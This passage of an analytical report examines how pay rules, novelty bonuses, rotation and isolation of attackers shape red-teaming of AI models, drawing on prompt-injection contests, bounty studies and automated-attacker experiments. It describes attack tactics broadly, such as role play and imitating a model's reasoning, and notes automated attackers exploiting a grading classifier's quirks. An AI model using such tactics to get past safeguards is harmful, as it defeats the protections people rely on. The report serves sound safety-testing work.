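However, many teams never made the repairs. Fixes covered 24% of accepted reports in the spring contest (2,252 of 9,482) and 39% in the autumn (966 of 2,482). The remaining reports kept their full points even if they were duplicates. Ruef and colleagues suspect that teams far from winning saw no point in fixing their programs, and that students on the associated course needed only a minimum score to pass. Where teams did make repairs, each fix resolved about six reports on average, so duplicates were common even though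 the rules penalised them.

Ruef and colleagues made a security fault worth four times as much as an ordinary fault in their 2015 contest, up from twice as much in an earlier one. They say the outcomes improved, but they had also changed the performance tests, and they were trying to attract more serious faults rather than more varied ones.

### OpenAI's shared bounty

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used a divided reward with human red-teamers in *IH-Challenge*. OpenAI had trained a model to obey its developers' instructions when a user's instructions conflict with them. In the study, 127 workers attacked three systems: the original model, the trained model, and the trained model with a monitor that checked its replies. There were 19 types of task, and each worker attacked ten combinations of system and task type.

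Workers received base pay. OpenAI also added \$30 to a combination's bounty for each worker assigned to it, and the workers who succeeded shared the bounty. Most combinations had 17 workers, so the usual bounty was \$510.

If the winners share equally, each receives \$30 divided by the proportion of workers who succeeded. The table shows this amount at the average success rates.

| System | Workers who succeeded | Winners out of 17 | Payment per winner |
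|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.2% | 6.2 | \$83 |
| Trained model | 11.7% | 2.0 | \$256 |
| Trained model with monitor | 7.1% | 1.2 | \$423 |

This arrangement solves part of the break-even problem, because the payment rises with difficulty and the organiser doesn't have to estimate the success rate beforehand. Guo and colleagues say it encourages people to work hard on difficult tasks. Workers made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against the original. They may have tried harder against the trained model, or fewer of them may have succeeded early and stopped.

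Guo and colleagues also wanted to discourage workers from sharing attacks, because sharing would make individual workers look more capable than they were. A sole winner's payment falls from \$510 to \$255 if they pass the attack to one colleague. Discouraging sharing also helps organisers study convergence, since similar attacks are then more likely to be independent discoveries.

But two workers can still gain by trading attacks. Suppose each has beaten a different combination that three other people have also beaten, and would receive \$127.50. If they trade, each combination will have five winners, and each trader will receive \$102 for each of the two combinations, or \$204 in total. The other winners' shares will fall from \$127.50 to \$102. Trading would gain the two workers nothing under a first-finder rule, because a second report of the same attack earns nothing.

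The bounty also rewards success on a difficult combination regardless of which attack was used. If five of six winners used role play and the sixth used a different tactic, each receives \$85. An organiser who wants variety could first divide the \$510 equally among the tactics that worked, then divide each tactic's share equally among the people who used it. The five who used role play would then receive \$51 each, and the sixth would receive \$255.

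### A prize for the shortest attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt-injection contest with a very different incentive, which was to keep attacks short. For each challenge, the organisers offered \$200 for the shortest successful attack. A successful attack also scored 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. The seven highest scorers won between \$250 and \$8,000.

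Nasr and colleagues hoped this would encourage people to keep improving their attacks and find innovative solutions. It may encourage innovation once an attack can't be made any shorter, because a contestant then needs a different idea to beat it. Until then, a contestant can beat a working attack by removing a word from it. A new tactic that needs a long backstory has almost no chance of winning the \$200.

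The scoring did little to change this. A 50-token attack scored 4,950, only about 2% more than the 4,850 for a 150-token attack. Novelty earned no points, so a contestant who wanted a high score had no reason to abandon a short attack that worked.

### What a fair comparison would need

None of the four exercises included a group that did the same work for different pay. Brucks and Huang's Frisbee contest comes closer because it compared people who competed on creativity with people who competed on quantity. Those who competed on creativity had fewer novel ideas, but the two groups' instructions differed as well as their rewards.

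A trial with red-teamers would also have to hold the budget constant. In the earlier example, \$900 buys 300 successes with the known template or ten new ones at \$90 each. If an organiser added a bonus to the usual payments, attacks might become more varied only because people worked longer for the extra money. The trial should instead randomly assign people to one of two payment rules, give both groups the same total budget, and count the distinct tactics in each group's successful attacks.

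### Automated attackers with and without a novelty reward

Researchers can train copies of the same attacking model with different rewards, which makes the comparison much cleaner. Beutel and colleagues did this in 2024 with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. One of the methods they used for comparison was curiosity-driven red-teaming (Hong and colleagues, 2024), which rewards an attacker for differing from its earlier attacks. The table gives averages over three training runs. Variety of style is the distance between attacks after removing differences in the harm sought.

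| What the attacker received rewards for | Variety | Variety of style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no attack training) | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Success | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Success and curiosity | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Success, an assigned harm and closeness to an example | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| The same, plus novelty | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, plus novelty of style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

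The reward for novelty of style raised variety of style from 0.31 to 0.48 but lowered the success rate by ten percentage points. Assigning harms and examples had already raised variety of style from 0.05 to 0.31, a larger gain. Part of the novelty reward was for staying close to an example attack, and each harm had its own example, so anchoring to the examples probably made this collection more varied.

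The lower success rate may matter little in practice. Each attacker wrote ten attacks per harm, and at least one of the ten succeeded every time, both for the success-only attacker and for the attackers with a novelty reward.

The novelty reward has a more serious drawback when success means producing the assigned harm, rather than any reply that OpenAI's moderation filter flags as harmful. By that stricter standard, success fell from 15% without the reward to 3% with it. Beutel and colleagues found that attackers had trouble meeting both standards and often concentrated on the filter. A red-teamer paid a bonus for novelty might similarly drift from the assignment towards whatever is easiest to present as new.

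The results also varied a lot between runs, especially for the curiosity method, whose success rate had a reported spread of 42 percentage points. In a separate test on prompt injections, the reward for novel style raised stylistic variety only from 0.56 to 0.62, and success rose from 32% to 35%. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

### Later tests of curiosity

In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) retested the curiosity reward and developed an alternative. Their main target was a small model based on GPT-2, which is far easier to attack than GPT-4 Turbo. Both variety scores cover only successful attacks, and higher scores mean more variety.

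| Reward | Success rate | Variety of words | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.031 |
| Success and curiosity | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.360 |
| DiveR-CT, high success target | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.378 |
| DiveR-CT, medium success target | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.391 |
| DiveR-CT, low success target | 48.5% | 0.843 | 0.402 |

Against this weak target, the curiosity method made attacks much more varied while lowering the success rate by less than two percentage points. Beutel and colleagues saw a much larger drop, of 27 points. Zhao and colleagues also saw the curiosity method's success rate fall sharply when they used it against two better-protected Llama models. This is probably because the method adds its rewards for success and novelty with fixed weights, so the attacker can still earn the novelty reward when success is rare.

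Beutel and colleagues multiplied the rewards for success and novelty instead of adding them. Suppose one attack scores 0.1 for success and 0.9 for novelty, and another scores 0.6 on both. Adding the scores gives similar totals, 1.0 and 1.2. Multiplying them gives 0.09 and 0.36, so the second attack's reward is four times as large. An organiser who pays people can get a similar effect by paying the novelty bonus only for attacks that succeed.

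Zhao and colleagues found another flaw in the curiosity reward, which depends on a new attack's average similarity to all earlier ones. A single copy barely changes that average once the collection is large, as with the logos in Wooten and Ulrich's contests, so an attacker can find one strange attack and keep repeating it.

DiveR-CT instead compares each attack with its 16 closest matches. The first copy of an attack unlike any other would have an average similarity of about 0.06, but after 16 copies the average would be 1 and no novelty reward would be left. An organiser paying people could compare each attack with only its closest match, so that even the first copy would earn nothing extra.

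DiveR-CT also stops rewarding additional success once the attacker reaches a target success rate, which lets training focus on variety. Lowering the target brought diminishing gains in variety. Between the highest and lowest targets, the success rate fell by 38 percentage points, while variety of meaning rose only from 0.378 to 0.402.

The extra variety was useful for training. Zhao and colleagues trained the target to refuse successful attacks from each method, then tested it on other collections of attacks. The target was safer after training on the curiosity method's attacks than on the success-only attacker's, and safest after training on DiveR-CT's. It was tiny by current standards, so the size of the benefit may differ for today's models.

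People may respond to a bonus differently from how these attackers responded to a reward, because before writing anything they can decide that the bonus isn't worth the effort or guess how the grader measures novelty.

### Disguising an old attack as a new one

A bonus large enough to make searching worthwhile also makes cheating profitable. In the break-even example, suppose a red-teamer disguises the template, spending four minutes on each attack instead of two, and the attacks still succeed 30% of the time. That gives 4.5 successes an hour. If the organiser pays \$90 for each success that passes as new and \$3 for each one that doesn't, the red-teamer earns more than the honest \$27 an hour once about 3.5% of them pass. If 10% pass, the red-teamer earns about \$53 an hour.

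Paying nothing for attacks that the grader rejects as copies would raise the first figure to about 6.7%, but it would also punish people who believed their attack was new. The organiser could instead limit how many bonus claims each person can make, much as Ruef and colleagues limited reports, so that people submit only their best candidates.

Software alone probably won't catch enough old attacks disguised as new ones, because similarity measures reflect wording and subject more than tactic. But it can find the closest earlier attacks in the whole collection, and a person who doesn't know who wrote the new attack can then decide whether the tactic is the same.

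Graders could also adapt the repair test from Ruef and colleagues' contests. They would build a filter that stops the earlier attack and check whether the supposedly new one gets past it. A broad filter may stop unrelated attacks, and a narrow one may miss a simple paraphrase, so the test would work best as one piece of evidence in a disputed case.

### Novel attacks that do no harm

It is easy to write something nobody has submitted before if it doesn't have to work. Graders should therefore check that an attack succeeds, and that it causes the assigned harm or another serious one, before judging whether it is new. Repeating the attack several times would rule out lucky results.

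Scoring attacks with a second judge also helps. Zhao and colleagues rescored their attacks with a classifier that the attackers had not trained against. The success-only attacker did much worse on it, which suggests that many of its attacks had exploited quirks of the first classifier. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, automatic scoring sometimes failed, and human judges decided appeals.

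### Disputes over who was first

A bonus for novelty needs a rule for when two attacks count as the same discovery, because timestamps only show which was submitted first. If "role play" is a single category, the first person to submit any role play takes the bonus, and a later attack that uses it in an entirely different way earns nothing extra. If the categories are very narrow, almost everyone can claim a discovery. The organiser should publish the rule before work starts, preferably with a way to appeal. Listing the known tactics would make the rule clearer, but it would also show those tactics to the red-teamers.

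Everyone who submits the same new tactic in the same week could share the bonus, so that no one has to rush to be first. But this would make trading attacks profitable again, so graders would have to look for nearly identical wording and for pairs of people who repeatedly win together.

### Secrecy

First-finder and shared payments both give people a reason to hide what they know from each other. This keeps their attacks independent, but colleagues may waste time on ideas that someone has already tried. When a later entry can take the prize from the current winner, contestants can also have a reason to hide an attack from the organiser. If the shortest attack wins, a contestant with a shorter one than the current winner's does best to submit it just before the deadline, when nobody has time to beat it.

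Organisers can reduce this by accepting attacks privately at any time and recording when each one arrived, without announcing the current best. They can also pay a small fixed amount for clear notes on failed ideas, which wouldn't reduce anyone's chance of a bonus. After the round ends and the organiser settles the payments, red-teamers lose nothing if others see their attacks.

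## Does it help to rotate attackers or keep them apart?

Novelty bonuses are meant to make the same people search more widely. An organiser can also bring in new people (pool rotation), move the existing people to new targets, or divide them into groups that don't communicate. New people may know tactics that nobody in the pool has tried. A new target may have weaknesses the old one lacked. Groups that can't see one another's work can't copy it, so one group's success doesn't stop the others from searching.

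No published experiment seems to have tested any of these measures on human red-teamers. The closest evidence comes from bug bounties and a programming contest.

### What newcomers need to bring

Suppose there are ten tactics that might work on a model, and each newcomer knows a random three of them. The chance that one person doesn't know a given tactic is 0.7, so the expected number of tactics that $n$ people know between them is

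$$10\,(1-0.7^{n})$$

Five people are expected to cover about 8.3 of the ten tactics. The first contributes 3, and the others add about 2.1, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.7. A sixth would add only 0.5.

If the company trains all five people on the same three tactics and they use nothing else, they cover only those three, and so would fifty people. Real newcomers probably fall somewhere in between. If everyone already knows the same two popular tactics, such as role play, plus a random one of the other eight, five people would cover about 5.9 tactics on average.

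Whether rotating attackers helps therefore depends on what the newcomers see first. If a company replaces its whole pool but gives the new people the old attack library right away, it may get much the same attacks as before. It would learn more by collecting each newcomer's first attacks before training them.

Replacing everyone may also be unnecessary. If each person knows a random three tactics, replacing two of the five people after the first round raises the expected number of tactics tried over both rounds from 8.3 to 9.2, while replacing all five raises it to 9.7. Replacing two therefore gives more than half the gain, assuming that people try every tactic they know.

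### Newcomers in bug bounties

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public bug bounties on HackerOne, a platform that runs them for companies. They recorded every reward these programmes paid between the platform's launch in December 2013 and February 2016. They used these records to estimate how often the same person went on to find a second bug, a third and so on.

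The table compares a person's tenth bug with their first, using the curves that Maillart and colleagues fitted. The last row is the expected payoff, which they define as the product of the two rows above it.

| | Within one programme | Across all programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth bugs for every 1,000 first bugs | 14 | 89 |
| Total reward after ten bugs, compared with one | 25 times | 17 times |
| Expected payoff, compared with the first bug | 0.35 | 1.5 |

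Within one programme, rewards grow too slowly to make up for how rarely people find a tenth bug. Expected payoff rises slightly across all programmes, so people do better by searching in many of them.

The number of bugs a programme received grew roughly as the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers would receive about 2.14 times as many bugs. Discoveries usually came in a rush after launch and then slowed. On the fitted curve, a programme receives about 40% as many valid reports in its tenth week as in its first, and about 20% as many after a year. Some programmes were exceptions, including Twitter's, where the rate stayed almost constant.

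Maillart and colleagues explain these patterns by differences between people. Each researcher has particular skills and a way of thinking, finds the bugs that these reveal, and then struggles to find more. Maillart and colleagues advise programmes to spend money on recruiting new participants instead of on keeping those who have already done well.

The data support this advice less firmly than the curves make it seem, because they show who received a reward but not how long anyone searched. A person who stopped after three bugs may have run out of ideas or found better-paid work elsewhere. The second explanation accounts for some of the decline, since each additional programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one. The size of the limit on each person is also unclear, because the paper gives the upper cut-off as about 40 bugs per programme in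 its text but about 400 in a caption.

The link between the number of researchers and the number of bugs found may overstate what newcomers add. A large company with a lot of faulty software will attract more researchers and also have more bugs to find. The data also apparently leave out people who searched and found nothing.

### Moving people to new targets

The bounty figures support moving people between programmes as well as replacing them. But a person who finds more bugs after moving doesn't necessarily find different kinds. Maillart and colleagues note that some researchers specialise in one type of vulnerability, so they may look for the same type in each new programme.

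In the 2025 prompt-injection contest, four contestants also each reused a template across several scenarios and models. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against two open-weight models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, rose sharply around the time contestants discovered templates that worked widely. Giving these contestants another model to attack would probably have produced more successes without a new tactic.

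Moving attackers to a different kind of system looks more promising. Dziemian and colleagues ranked strategies separately for agents that use software tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a computer screen. Only one strategy appeared in the top three for more than one kind of agent. When they ranked strategies by model family, imitating the model's own reasoning was among the best against OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and open-weight models.

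A red-teamer may therefore be able to keep the same routine when moving from one chatbot to another, but probably has to change it when moving from a chatbot to a coding agent. This is tentative, because contestants chose their own targets and a few persistent people could have affected the rankings. The goals also differed between the kinds of agent, which would favour different strategies even if the agents had the same weaknesses.

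### How many separate groups?

In the earlier example of shared feedback, ten attackers had two tactics that each worked 20% of the time, and they all copied whichever succeeded first. Suppose the organiser instead divides them into equal groups that share results only within the group. Everyone makes one attempt per round.

| Groups | People in each | Chance that everyone settles on the same tactic | Average rounds until a group's first success |
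|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 6% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.2% | 5.0 |

Splitting the attackers into two groups preserves both tactics in only half of cases. Splitting them into five pairs almost always preserves both, and each pair takes a little over half as long to succeed as a person working alone. Very small groups may therefore be a good compromise, provided their members don't all start with the same training.

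Once every group has found something that works, the organiser has a record of their tactics and loses less by letting the groups talk. The timing of sharing may therefore matter more than whether people share their work at all.

### Sharing during a contest or after it

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, studied 733 members of TopCoder, a programming contest platform, to test the timing of sharing. The task came from Harvard Medical School. Participants had two weeks to write a program that identified, as quickly and accurately as possible, which gene segments made up each genetic sequence in a large set.

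The researchers ranked everyone by skill. Starting from the top, they took three people at a time and randomly assigned one to each group, so the groups had similar abilities.

| Group | People | What they could see |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing throughout | 245 | The full code of every submission, as soon as it arrived |
| Sharing at the end | 244 | No one else's code until the contest was over |
| Mixed | 244 | No one else's code in the first week, then everything |

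Everyone could submit as often as they liked and received a score each time. Even people who couldn't see any code knew how the others in their group were scoring.

Sharing throughout produced better programs at lower cost, but people tried fewer approaches and concentrated on improving those that already worked. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a record of such trials, more people took part and worked harder when sharing came only at the end. They tried a wider range of approaches but spent considerable effort on inferior ones. Boudreau and Lakhani say the mixed group's results supported the main comparison.

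This is one of the clearest results in favour of full sharing, but each rule had only one trial. People in the same group saw the same code or competed with the same rivals, so their choices were not independent. An excellent program posted in the sharing group on the second day, for example, could have affected everyone else in that group. Another contest under the same rule might have gone differently. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against assuming that sharing would produce better results elsewhere, and regard the trade-off between reuse and independent search as the finding that generalises.

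The groups' rewards differed too. When sharing came at the end, all the prize money went to the people with the best programs, but when people shared throughout, part of it went to those whose earlier code the winners had used. This gave people a reason to share good code, but the experiment therefore tested a combination of sharing and payment.

Boudreau and Lakhani predicted that sharing would make contestants converge, because copying a successful approach takes less effort and is less risky than starting a new one. They also considered the possibility that contestants would spread out, since those who see that an approach is crowded may expect a better return from one that nobody has tried. In red-teaming, the payment rule could encourage people to spread out, because someone who earns nothing for a known tactic has a reason to read the library in order to avoid what is in it.

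When to share attacks also depends on the purpose of the exercise. The Innovation Growth Lab suggests that sharing during the work is more useful when people already know an effective solution, and that sharing afterwards may be better when they don't. A company that has found one serious attack can show it to everyone to test how reliable it is, but should keep people apart for longer if it wants to find out what else could go wrong.

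### Two vendors, one set of harms

AI companies sometimes hire more than one red-teaming vendor, which gives them separate groups without extra planning. For example, Reflection, which makes open-weight models, bought 1,000 hours of red-teaming from Handshake and 500 hours from Mercor, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Both vendors tested successive versions of the model across the same 13 categories of harm, and Reflection trained later versions on the failures they found.

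Reflection reports no comparison of the two vendors' attacks, so we can't tell whether the second vendor added anything except more hours. A comparison would have been useful. If one vendor finds $a$ different failures, the other finds $b$, and $m$ of these are the same, a standard estimate of the total number of failures is

$$N \approx \frac{a \times b}{m}$$

Suppose one vendor finds 20 failures and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. Together they have found 25, and the estimated total is 30, so about five are still undiscovered. If they have only 3 in common, they have found 32, but the estimated total is 100. A small overlap therefore suggests that most failures are still undiscovered.

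This estimate requires both vendors to test the same version of the model and to work independently. Freelancers may work for more than one vendor, and separate vendors may teach the same list of tactics. Either would increase the overlap and make the search look more complete than it was. The estimate is also too low if some failures are so hard to find that both vendors will probably miss them. An organiser could ask each vendor what its training covers and, where privacy rules allow, check whether the same people work for both.

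Handshake and Mercor, along with a third vendor, also supplied the conversations for Reflection's safety test. About half of the 1,500 conversations include attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Reflection's model, Beam, refused or redirected 88.9% of the harmful requests, more than the other open-weight models tested.

If the same people, or people trained the same way, wrote both the attacks used to train Beam and the test conversations, Beam may have had an advantage over the other models. We can't tell from the published results whether this happened. Reflection could have reduced the risk by reserving one vendor for the test and using the others only for training.

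### What rotation costs

A newcomer may know a new tactic but lack the skill to make it work. This matters most on well-defended models. The attacks that fully defeated Anthropic's classifiers took tens of hours to develop, so a company that replaced its attackers after twenty hours would probably have missed them.

The best attackers are also hard to replace. Dziemian and colleagues say that a small number of skilled contestants disproportionately influenced their results. *Bug Bounties*, an article on the technology careers site Dice, reports a similar view from MIT about ordinary software security, that a few elite hackers find the flaws while most participants lack the skill.

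This seems to contradict Maillart and colleagues' advice to favour newcomers, but much of the difference comes from who pays for failed attempts. A company running a bug bounty pays only for valid reports, so a newcomer who finds nothing costs it little. A company that pays red-teamers by the hour also pays for the newcomer's training and unsuccessful attempts.

Suppose that 20 red-teamers each work 40 hours in a round and that a newcomer needs 8 hours of training. Replacing all 20 uses 160 of the 800 hours. Replacing five uses 40 and keeps 15 people who already know the target. As in the coverage example, partial rotation may bring much of the benefit with far less time spent on training. The organiser could keep experienced people on the hardest targets and use newcomers where a simple attack might still work.

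Rotation also increases the number of people who have seen an unreleased model and know how to attack it. Maillart and colleagues warn of a related danger in bug bounties, where some people may sell what they find on the black market if programmes encourage them to move around but make payment slow or uncertain. A company that rotates its red-teamers should therefore pay people before they leave and fix the most serious weaknesses quickly. Keeping groups apart reduces what any one person can leak, since nobody sees all the attacks.

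### What repeated contests can't show

Public prompt-injection contests might seem like a natural test of rotation, since some people return for later rounds and others are new. For the contest that Dziemian and colleagues described, Reflection lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026.

But the organisers planned to use new scenarios and the latest models each time. If a later round produces more varied attacks, the new people, the new scenarios or the new models could be responsible. Even the first contest changed as it went on, because scenarios were released in waves and GPT-5.1 was added partway through.

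The rounds also affect one another. Developers receive the successful attacks on their own models and can train later models to resist them. A returning contestant whose favourite attack no longer works may have to invent another, which would make experienced people look more inventive than they would have been against an unchanged model. Contestants who did badly may not come back, so those who return are probably better than average.

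To separate these effects, an organiser needs both returning and new attackers on both old and new targets. The figures below, invented to illustrate the comparison, give the number of previously unseen tactics per 1,000 attempts.

| | Old targets | New targets |
|---|---|---|
| Returning contestants | 2 | 6 |
| New contestants | 5 | 9 |

An organiser who changed both the targets and the people at once would see a rise from 2 to 9 tactics but couldn't tell how much each change contributed. With all four figures, the organiser can see that new targets add four tactics and new people add three. If changing both gave 15 tactics instead of 9, new people would be adding more on new targets than on old ones, and it would make sense to change both together.

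A public contest could collect these figures by keeping a few old scenarios and one unchanged open-weight model in every round, and randomly assigning which targets each person attacks first. The contest couldn't choose who comes back, but a company with its own pool of red-teamers could randomly choose who stays on a project and who is replaced by a newcomer.
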